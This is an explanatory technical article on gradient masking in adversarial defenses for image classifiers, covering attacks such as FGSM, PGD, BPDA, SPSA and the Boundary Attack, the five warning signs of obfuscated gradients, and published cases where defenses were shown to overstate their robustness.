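# Diagnostic Tests for Gradient Masking in Adversarial Defenses

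## What is gradient masking, and why does a failed attack prove so little?

Gradient masking occurs when a machine-learning model's gradients do not help an attacker find inputs that would fool the model, although such inputs exist. For an image classifier, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, each showing how fast the model's error would grow if that pixel became slightly brighter. Most attacks on classifiers use these numbers to decide how to change the image. When the numbers are zero, random or misleading, the attacks fail and the model looks safer than it is. Researchers who test defenses have collected a few simple checks to detect this.

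An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled an image by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They traced the weakness to the way neural networks add up weighted inputs. Suppose a model sums n pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, changes the total by ε·m·n. Because n is large, the total can change a lot even though no single pixel changes visibly.

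### Threat models, budgets and the two basic attacks

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, a particular one. The main limit on capability is the budget, ε, which is the largest change to the input that the threat model allows. Researchers most often measure the change with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one pixel value. A common budget for small color photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

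Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. What a defender would like to know is this share against the best attack that the budget permits, and nobody can usually compute that. Random testing is a poor substitute. Carlini and colleagues give the case of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing the failure. So evaluators go looking for failures on purpose. They take the model's loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer y a low probability, and search for the allowed input that makes it as high as possible:

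maximize L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The cheapest search is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once, at the original input x, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

If the loss were a straight slope all the way to the edge of the budget, this would be the best possible attack. Real losses curve. The iterative attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), therefore takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each point it reaches:

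xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget, and evaluators often repeat it from several starting points.

Both attacks need the target model's gradient, so they are normally white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. The attacker can still try a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on an accessible model and tests them on the target. This works surprisingly often, because models that learned the same task tend to share mistakes. Carlini and colleagues hold that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design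 secret.

### Two explanations for every failure

A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, because anyone can check that the changed image is within the budget and misclassified. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this asymmetry, in which an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

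A toy model makes the difficulty plain. Let the input be a single number, and let the attacker move it by up to 8 units in either direction. Call the move δ, and suppose the loss behaves as follows:

L(δ) = 0.1 when δ ≤ 2
L(δ) = 0.1 + 0.3 · (δ − 2) when δ > 2

Suppose also that there are two classes and that the loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class. The model then misclassifies the input once the loss passes ln 2, about 0.69, which happens just before δ reaches 4. Every δ from there up to 8 gives an adversarial example, so about a quarter of the perturbations the attacker may try succeed. At δ = 8, the model gives the right class a probability of 15%.

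FGSM starts from δ = 0, where the loss is flat. The slope is zero, so its sign is zero and the attack returns the original input. PGD from the same starting point repeats this at every step, so ten thousand steps achieve no more than one. A second model, whose loss is 0.1 over the whole range, really is robust within the budget. Both attacks produce the same results on the two models, so an evaluator who has only those results cannot tell the models apart.

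Random starts easily solve the problem in the toy example. A PGD run from a random point has a 3/8 chance of starting on the slope and climbing to the edge, so ten random starts find an adversarial example about 99% of the time. But an image has thousands of dimensions instead of one, so we can't assume random starts will work as well there.

Flat losses of this kind occur in practice, even when nobody intends them. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained undefended classifiers to tell filled from empty bubbles on ballot papers. For one of them, a 20-layer convolutional network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 test images. The network was so confident that its raw scores for the two classes (the logits) could be as far apart as 49.2 and −48.6. When converted to probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic, these round to exactly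 1 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a product that includes the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, and because that difference is now zero, the whole gradient is zero.

Mahmood and colleagues' results for the same architecture, trained on a harder set of marks, show how far off the measured robust accuracy can be. Under a strong version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy was 64.4% at a budget of 255/255, which allows the attacker to replace the image with any other image. When they replaced the loss with the difference between the two logits, which does not round to zero, and kept the rest of the attack the same, robust accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255.

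A failed attack is still some evidence of robustness, but how much depends on the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, both for ordinary networks and for networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated along the way. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not find much better points than PGD does. But they could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, and the loss may behave differently in a defense that changes the architecture or puts something in front of the classifier. New defenses make such changes, so the conjecture is least reliable for the models that evaluators most want to apply it to.

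### How masking got its name

Researchers learned to worry about gradient masking from defensive distillation, a defense that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's softened outputs, dividing the logits by a constant T (the temperature) during training but not afterward. On the first model they tested, the success rate of an existing attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45%. They also reported that gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, and interpreted this as a sign that the model had become less sensitive to changes in its input.

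Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the attack had stopped working. Training with T = 100 had raised the average magnitude of the logits to 482, compared with 5.8 in an undistilled network, and the attack failed on logits that large. They divided the logits by T before computing the gradient, made two other small changes, and reached a success rate of 96.4%. The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation made the network more robust. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they built three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

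Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defenses that "construct a model that does not have useful gradients". Their example was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which has no gradient to follow because it copies the label of the most similar training image. They also showed why hiding the gradient does not help. An attacker can query the defended model, train a substitute on its answers, and attack the substitute. This transfer attack worked against distilled networks at every temperature they tried, so adversarial examples existed even though FGSM run directly on the distilled network failed to find them.

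Training can produce gradient masking even when nobody designs it into the model. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) studied networks trained on one-step adversarial examples. A network can do well in such training by becoming robust, or by bending its loss sharply close to each input, so that the one-step attack points the wrong way and produces harmless changes. They found the second. The gradients of one such network were misleading but not small. They were larger on average than those of an ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), so masking does not always look like the flat stretch in the toy example.

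In a more recent case, *Keep It Real* (2025) examined a defense that compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. The paper replaced the defense's gradient with random noise, and the attack did about as well as before. It concluded that the apparent robustness came from masking, since a gradient that works no better than noise gives the attacker no useful information.

### Obfuscated gradients

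By early 2018, many defenses seemed to withstand PGD. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for gradient masking that results from the defense's design. They broke six of these defenses completely and one partly, under each defense's original threat model. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

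They sorted the trouble into three types.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation in the defense is not differentiable or the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), so most tiny changes to a pixel have no effect. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. One defense rescaled every image to a random size and padded it at random, so a gradient computed for one draw was unreliable for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, as in PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to rebuild the image before classifying it.

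For the first two types, Athalye and colleagues used two techniques that later evaluations have also used. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) averages the gradient over many draws of the defense's randomness. Against one randomized defense, ten draws per step were enough. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real model forward, but on the backward pass it replaces the part that lacks a useful gradient with a differentiable stand-in. If a preprocessing step returns something close to its input, the stand-in can return its input unchanged.

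With a perturbation budget of 0.031, BPDA reduced the robust accuracy of thermometer encoding without adversarial training from 50% to 0%, and EoT reduced that of the random-resizing defense from 32.8% to 0%. BPDA also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. PixelDefend's inventors had dismissed an attack through the whole pipeline as too difficult because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. Those obstacles made the attack harder but did not remove any adversarial examples.

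### Five warning signs

Along with the attacks, Athalye and colleagues published a list of five behaviors that suggest an attack is failing for reasons other than real robustness. Later researchers often use the list as a checklist.

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative attacks. An iterative attacker could always take one full-size step and stop, so more steps should never hurt. If they do, the iterative attack has probably become stuck.
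2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. An attacker with full access can ignore the gradients and run any black-box attack.
3. Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success. With no limit on the size of the change, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
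5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change that a budget of 4/255 allows, a budget of 8/255 allows as well.

The toy model shows four of these signs at once. PGD from the original input fails at every budget, including an unlimited one, while a quarter of random draws succeed, as would a transfer attack from any model whose loss rises to the right. The remaining sign appears if the loss has a small bump, rising from 0.1 at δ = 0 to 0.3 at δ = 1, falling back to 0.1 at δ = 2, and then climbing as before. FGSM finds an upward slope, jumps to δ = 8 and fools the model. PGD with steps of 0.25 climbs the bump and then oscillates around its top.

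All five tests rest on one argument. If a stronger attacker has every option a weaker one has, plus some others, the stronger attacker's best result must be at least as good. So if the attack standing in for the stronger attacker does worse, it is not the best attack available to that attacker, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. This argument is close to a proof. It requires no theory about the defense, and it holds whatever caused the attack to fail.

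The argument concerns the best possible attackers, but evaluators run particular programs with particular settings. An inversion between two programs shows that the attack is at fault, but not that masking is the cause, since a badly chosen step size can produce the same pattern. It also does not show how far the true robust accuracy lies below the measured one.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence that gradients are not masked than failing them is that they are. If the results come out in the expected order, each attack may be close to the best available, or all of them may be falling short, the weak ones by more. The 2018 list came with the caveat that the behaviors "may not perfectly characterize all cases of masked gradients". Carlini and colleagues, whose 2019 checklist includes versions of the same tests, call its items neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation and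 expect that some completely ineffective defenses satisfy every one.

Researchers have often treated passing a diagnostic test as stronger evidence against masking than it is. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which proposes a training method for spiking neural networks (networks whose units communicate in brief pulses), checked its approximate gradients against the five tests and reported no obfuscation. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, begins its case against obfuscation by noting that transfer attacks had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a large one. Both results are some evidence against masking, because masking often disturbs the expected order of attack strength, but neither rules it out.

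Some researchers try to design defenses that avoid gradient masking. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced a non-differentiable selection step with a differentiable one to lower the risk of obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient-based attacks and one black-box attack, is now the usual tool for measuring robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes it as a standard developed in response to the failures of earlier evaluations. AutoAttack makes a weak evaluation less likely, but its attacks were chosen without knowledge of the defense being tested. When they all fail, either the model is robust or the attacks missed adversarial examples that exist.

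## What does it mean if a one-step attack beats an iterative one?

When FGSM fools a model on more images than PGD does at the same budget, the PGD run is suspect. Athalye and colleagues suppose that PGD may be stuck at a local maximum. Carlini and colleagues say only that the iterative attack is often incorrect, so the cause could also be an ordinary bug.

### Why PGD does not quite contain FGSM

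PGD becomes FGSM if the attacker sets the step size α equal to the budget ε, starts from the original image and stops after one step. Evaluators rarely choose those settings; a common step size is a quarter of the budget. PGD's first step then goes in the same direction as FGSM's but only a quarter as far, and PGD computes a new gradient before the next step. It reaches FGSM's end point after four steps only if no pixel's gradient changes sign along the way. With a random start, even the first gradient differs, because PGD computes it at a different point. For this reason *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial machine-learning services, removed the random start from PGD before comparing it with FGSM.

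FGSM can succeed on a particular image where a sound PGD run fails. Over a whole test set, however, FGSM should rarely beat PGD, since the extra steps normally gain more images than they lose. Evaluators can count an image as fooled if either attack fools it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for any set of attacks, so that the combined attack cannot do worse than FGSM. The images that only FGSM fools are a good place to start looking for a fault in PGD.

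### How PGD gets stuck

In the toy model with a small bump in its loss, PGD climbed the bump and then oscillated around its top, while FGSM jumped over it. When PGD gets stuck on real images, it is usually at the edge of the allowed region, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025). With a fixed step size, PGD's next move depends only on its current point, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same moves forever.

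An example with two pixels shows how an iterative attack can get stuck. Suppose pixel A is already at its upper limit, and the loss peaks just beyond that limit. Every step pushes A over the limit, and the projection puts it back. Pixel B jumps back and forth across the peak because the step is too long to land on it. The attack alternates between two points and never gets closer to the peak.

On a model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, Doldo and colleagues saw one PGD run enter a cycle of two points after 845 steps and another enter a cycle of four after 934. Most cycles started much sooner. The team attacked 12 defended models with up to 1,000 PGD steps of size ε/4. Successful attacks typically needed two or three steps. When PGD failed on an image, the typical run on eight of the 12 models was in a cycle within 100 steps, so a reported "1,000-step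 PGD" attack on such a model is in effect an attack of fewer than 100 steps.

The cycles barely weakened PGD on these models. Jumping to a new random start whenever a cycle began lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on the seven models where the team tried it. But all 12 models came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models that others had already tested with strong attacks. On a model whose loss has a bump near every input, PGD could cycle around the bump on most of the test set, and FGSM would then succeed more often.

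PGD can also fail because it receives the wrong gradient. This happened with SABRE, a defense accepted at a leading security conference in 2024 that filters noise out of an input before classification. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that SABRE's robust accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM, 95.40% under seven steps of PGD and 95.68% under 20. The evaluation code had applied BPDA to the filter, which was already differentiable, and so had replaced a useful gradient with a much poorer one. When Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper, a one-line change, robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell below 5%, and with 100 steps it fell to 0%.

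SABRE's designers replied that iterative attacks would do better only if they left misclassified samples alone, which the standard implementations do not do. This is a fair description of the software, since Doldo and colleagues also note that three widely used attack libraries run every step without checking whether they have already found an adversarial example. But it does not justify the reported numbers, because a real attacker can leave a misclassified recording as it is. A correct evaluation could not have reported more than 83.57%, whatever the number of steps.

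The designers revised their code three times. On the last version, PGD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by flipping the sign of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

### When the one-step attack does far worse

An iterative attack is expected to beat a one-step attack, so doing worse is a warning sign. It is also informative if the iterative attack does very much better. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so if it fails on most images where PGD succeeds, that gradient is a poor guide to where the adversarial examples are.

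Researchers first encountered this when they trained models on FGSM examples to save computing time. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that such models, when trained on ImageNet, could be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, an effect it named label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and its change to the image is simple enough that a model may learn to recognize it and infer the label. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose changes are more varied.

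Label leaking does not fully explain the harmless perturbations that Tramèr and colleagues saw after one-step training, because undefended models, which had no chance to learn a hidden cue, also classified the perturbed images easily.

This kind of masking can set in suddenly, in a collapse researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to PGD falling to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while robustness to FGSM rises sharply. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while clean accuracy rose and the model continued to resist the FGSM attack used for training. The run would have looked successful from the training loop alone, but running ten-step PGD on some held-out images after each epoch would have revealed the collapse.

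Another test that takes little compute adds a small random move before the one-step attack. The random move uses part of the perturbation budget, so the gradient step must be shorter. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, treats it as suspicious if this attack still beats the plain one-step attack, since a random move should not improve on the actual gradient.

### Twenty-five models under the same attacks

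Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested 25 CIFAR-10 models against the same attacks. Three of the models were undefended, 11 had simple defenses, and 11 came from published papers. The attacks were FGSM, PGD (25 steps, each a tenth of the budget), AutoAttack, and SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient of the loss from random samples. The table gives the percent accuracy of eight of the models at a budget of 8/255. The models trained on PGD or FGSM examples used that budget in training unless the table states otherwise.

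| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (ResNet-18) | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-trained | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| FGSM-trained, no collapse | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 26.0 |
| FGSM-trained, collapsed | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM-trained at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
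| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

By FGSM accuracy alone, the collapsed model looks about twice as robust as the PGD-trained one (73.0% against 35.0%). Under PGD, it has no robustness, while the PGD-trained model keeps 29.5%. The same recipe, which Gomes calls extremely unstable, produced both the collapsed model and the healthy FGSM-trained one. The model trained at 16/255 was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is also a symptom of label leaking.

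Gomes does not state how many test images were used for these accuracies. The accuracies are multiples of 0.5 points, and SPSA's are multiples of 1 point, which would fit about 200 and 100 images respectively. The 5,000 samples per model that Gomes mentions were used for separate gradient measurements. If there were 200 test images, the difference between 35.0% and 29.5% is 11 images, so gaps of a few points deserve little weight, though the drop from 73.0% to 0.0% is not in doubt.

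FGSM never beat PGD on any of the 25 models, at either 8/255 or 16/255, and the closest result was a tie. Yet Gomes classes six of the models as masked, so this warning sign was absent from all six. Feature Scatter, a published variant of adversarial training, shows how this can happen. Its accuracy was 71.5% under FGSM and 67.5% under PGD, which is the expected order and a smaller gap than the PGD-trained model's. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.0%. FGSM and PGD had both fallen short of that by about 30 points, so comparing them could not reveal that both were too weak.

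Gomes proposes another sign of masking, a large difference in accuracy between a reasonable one-step attack and stronger attacks. In these results, accuracy under FGSM exceeds accuracy under AutoAttack by 6 to 12.5 points for the 16 defended models that Gomes does not class as masked, and by 32.5 to 77 points for the six masked ones. This separation is partly circular, because Gomes used the sign to help pick out the six. The test also requires a strong attack for comparison, and an evaluator who has one already knows the lower accuracy.

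A large gap between FGSM and PGD can also occur without gradient masking. The undefended ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, is 43 points more accurate under FGSM than under PGD. Its gradients are also a poor guide for a single full-budget step, but PGD reduces its accuracy to 0.0%, so the evaluation doesn't overstate its robustness.

Under this stricter rule, some defenses that pass the original test look questionable. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) lists its results for the five warning signs and concludes that its method does not mask gradients. For the one-step test, it reports 76.81% accuracy under one step of PGD and 44.83% under 40 steps. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 39.43%, 37 points below the one-step result, which is about the same gap as for Adversarial Interpolation. But one step of PGD is not necessarily FGSM. If the step covered only a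 quarter of the budget, the attack was far weaker than FGSM, and a wide gap would not be surprising.

### Checking that the attack has finished

Comparing two attacks means little if one of them stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss against the number of steps for a single input, where it should mostly move in the attacker's favor. If it does not, a smaller step size may help. They also recommend plotting the attack success rate against the number of steps. Once the success rate levels off, doubling the number of steps should not raise it. For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks with steps of 1/255 generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps to level off, although Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million.

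Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, ran this check on an adversarially trained ImageNet model, using a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255.

| PGD steps | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48.7 |
| 10 | 43.7 |
| 50 | 42.7 |
| 200 | 42.3 |

At this step size, PGD needs four steps to move a pixel to the edge of the perturbation budget, so a five-step attack has almost no steps left to adjust the perturbation. The model's accuracy falls 5 points between five and ten steps, but only 0.4 points over the last 150. This flattening supports Xie and colleagues' use of 42.3% as the converged figure.

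The step size needs its own check, because robust accuracy can level off at the wrong value if the step size is poorly chosen. On seven CIFAR models, Doldo and colleagues compared PGD at a fixed step size with APGD, the AutoAttack attack that adjusts its step size as it runs. PGD gave a lower robust accuracy on five of the models, by as much as 11 points, and APGD gave a lower one on the other two. Neither attack is reliably stronger, so an evaluator does best to try several step sizes and keep the most damaging result for each image. The same applies to random starts, and Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten has proved effective.

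When robust accuracy stops falling as an attack takes more steps, this shows only that more steps won't strengthen that attack. *MemLoss* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 52.23% after 40 steps of PGD, 52.13% after 200, and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000. The paper concludes that the attack is near its full strength and free of gradient obfuscation. The results support the first claim but are weak evidence for the second, because an attack stuck in a cycle would also give the same result at 500 steps as at 1,000.

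A flat curve of accuracy against steps can mean that the attack never moved, as with the third version of SABRE. That version added a line that rounded values inside the defense to a few fixed levels, which made the gradient exactly zero everywhere. PGD therefore had no gradient to follow, and the defense appeared to be 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. The accuracy curve would have been flat, and FGSM, given the same zero gradient, would have tied with PGD. Carlini turned the rounding off to compute the attack, turned it back on to test the results, and measured 0% accuracy. An evaluator can recognize this failure because the loss stays at its initial value from the first step on. In contrast, the model that Xie and colleagues tested lost more than six points of accuracy before its curve went flat.

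## What does it mean if an attack without gradients beats one with them?

If a black-box attack fools the model on images where PGD failed, PGD missed adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues call this "strong evidence for gradient masking", and they consider detecting masking the most important reason to run gradient-free attacks.

Evaluators probably rely on this sign more than on the other four, because the two attacks it compares can fail for different reasons. FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient, so a misleading gradient can weaken both, as happened with Feature Scatter. A gradient-free attack does not use the gradient that masking damages. The comparison also requires no knowledge of how the defense works, so a program can run it.

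*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the highest loss possible within the perturbation budget and the loss the attack reaches. Any attack that reaches a higher loss gives a lower bound on this gap. If PGD leaves a model 50% accurate and a black-box attack leaves it 20% accurate, PGD overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at least 30 points.

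Gradient-free attacks differ in what they need from the model and in what stops them.

| Attack | Needs from the model | Masking it gets around | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing, or labels for training a substitute | Every type | A target whose mistakes differ from the source's |
| Score-based (SPSA, Square) | Confidence scores | Missing, wrong or vanishing gradients | Rounded scores, wide flat regions, randomness |
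| Decision-based (Boundary Attack) | The predicted label | The same, and rounded scores | Randomness, too few queries |
| Random sampling | The predicted label | Every type | Adversarial examples that are rare within the budget |

### Transfer attacks

Gradient masking in the target model cannot interfere with a transfer attack, because the attack computes every gradient on the source model. The attack fails if the two models make different mistakes.

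Uesato and colleagues found an extreme case in the high-level guided denoiser, which won a 2017 competition for defenses. It passes each image through a network meant to remove adversarial changes before classification. Its designers had tested it with a transfer attack, using adversarial images made for the undefended classifier. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, the defense kept 75% accuracy. The denoiser is differentiable, so they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to 0%. More steps of the transfer attack would not necessarily have lowered accuracy further, because they optimize the images against the undefended classifier rather than the defended one.

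The choice of source model therefore matters, and Carlini and colleagues recommend one as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. If a defense adds layers to an ordinary network, that network is a natural first choice. Attacks on it work reliably and can produce images that it misclassifies with high confidence, which are more likely to transfer. But the denoiser shows that attacking only the ordinary network may not be enough, since a defense may remove exactly the changes that fool its undefended version.

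An adversarially trained model is a good second source of adversarial examples for a transfer attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack, but examples transferred from a standard adversarially trained model reduced this to 67%. Athalye and colleagues point out that the designers had published the transfer result themselves, so the warning sign was visible before anyone broke the defense. BPDA later reduced accuracy to 30%. The transfer attack had revealed the problem but produced only 13 points of that 50-point drop.

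Carlini and colleagues also suggest attacking an ensemble of source models, since an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. The models need to differ enough from one another. The designers of the random-resizing defense attacked 21 fixed versions of their own model together, which left 36% accuracy on ImageNet in Uesato and colleagues' replication. An attack that drew new random sizes and paddings at every step left 1%. The first attack's images may have overfit those 21 versions.

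Another option is to use a substitute model trained on the target's labels, the method that worked against defensive distillation. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested it on nine published defenses. After each round of training, the attacker shifts each image in a direction that changes the substitute's output, gets the target's labels for the shifted images and trains again, for four rounds in all.

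One of the nine defenses, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), replaces the network's activation function with a discontinuous one that keeps only the largest values. The transfer attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 38.5% when the source model was trained on the original labels, and to 13.5% when the source model was trained on the defense's own outputs.

### Attacks that use the model's scores

Score-based attacks need the model's confidence in each class. One of them, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), estimates a gradient by measuring how the loss changes over short distances. Uesato and colleagues use a loss f equal to the logit of the right class minus the highest other logit, so f falls below zero when the model is wrong. At each step, the attacker draws n random vectors v₁ to vₙ, each with +1 or −1 for every pixel, and computes:

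gᵢ = [f(xᵗ + c·vᵢ) − f(xᵗ − c·vᵢ)] / (2c) · vᵢ

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ − α · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n)

The constant c sets the distance, α is the step size, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. If f is nearly linear over the distance c, the fraction is approximately the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's slope times its +1 or −1. Multiplying this sum by one pixel's sign gives that pixel's slope plus all the other slopes with random signs. Those randomly signed terms average to zero over many draws, which leaves the pixel's slope. No step requires the model to be differentiable.

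SPSA broke two defenses that had blocked gradients. One compressed each image as a JPEG, which is a non-differentiable step, before classifying it. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 15% against transferred images and 0% against SPSA. The other, PixelDefend, was 75% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a transferred FGSM attack at a budget of 8/255. SPSA reduced this to about 10%, although Uesato and colleagues could only run it on 100 test images.

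They also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained model, expecting no masking. The model's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only two of the 1,000 images they tested. This is meaningful evidence that the gradients were sound, because SPSA had broken two defenses with blocked gradients.

SPSA can still get stuck on a flat loss. In the toy model from the first section, the loss is flat up to δ = 2 and rises after that. An attacker who starts at δ = 0 with c = 0.25 measures a loss of 0.1 on both sides and estimates a slope of zero, just as PGD does. With c = 3, the two losses are 0.4 and 0.1, and the estimate is 0.3/6 = 0.05, which points toward the adversarial examples. A defense that rounds its scores to a few levels causes the same problem, because small changes to the image leave the rounded scores unchanged.

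Randomness is a more common obstacle. If a defense's loss varies by s from one query to the next, each SPSA estimate has an error of about s/(√2·c) on every pixel. With c = 0.01, the value Uesato and colleagues used, a variation of 0.01 produces an error of about 0.7. Averaging 8,192 estimates, their usual number, divides the error by about 90 but requires 16,384 queries at every step, two per estimate. Carlini and colleagues name randomized models as the most common class that makes gradient-free attacks fail, and *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that even simple randomized ensembles defeated such attacks.

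The Square attack, the black-box member of AutoAttack, uses the model's output scores without estimating a gradient. As *RobustBlack* (2024) describes it, the attack picks a square at a random position in the image and moves the pixels inside it to the edge of the budget, up or down. It keeps the change if it worsens the model's loss, then tries another square. These large moves can jump over a narrow flat region. In the toy model, Square would try δ = 8 or δ = −8 and succeed as soon as it drew 8.

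*Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the attack of that name, reports that Square beat the white-box attacks in AutoAttack on all nine MNIST models tested. It also describes a case in which one run of Square brought robust accuracy close to zero while PGD and other black-box attacks suffered from masking. If one gradient-free attack fails, another may therefore still succeed. The MNIST result is harder to interpret because the paper recommends Square for models on which gradient attacks need many restarts and steps, so the white-box attacks may have stopped too early.

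### Attacks that use only the label

The Boundary Attack needs only the model's final answer. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, usually far outside the budget, and moves toward the original image in small random steps, discarding any step that makes the model answer correctly. The attack thus moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers, searching for the point closest to the original. It succeeds if that point is within the budget.

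This search works even when the loss is flat. In the toy model, an attacker who starts at δ = 8 can move back toward zero until the answer changes, just below δ = 4, without ever measuring the loss. Rounded scores and extreme logits do not affect the search either. Carlini and colleagues note that defenses are less likely to block such attacks by accident. They also report that the Boundary Attack often finds adversarial examples about as close to the original as the best white-box attacks do, but needs many more queries.

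Randomness is particularly harmful to this attack, which spends most of its time close to the boundary, where a little noise can change the model's answer. The attacker then keeps some bad steps and discards some good ones. Mahmood and colleagues left query-only attacks out of their study for this reason, citing evidence that adding a small amount of noise to the input may stop them.

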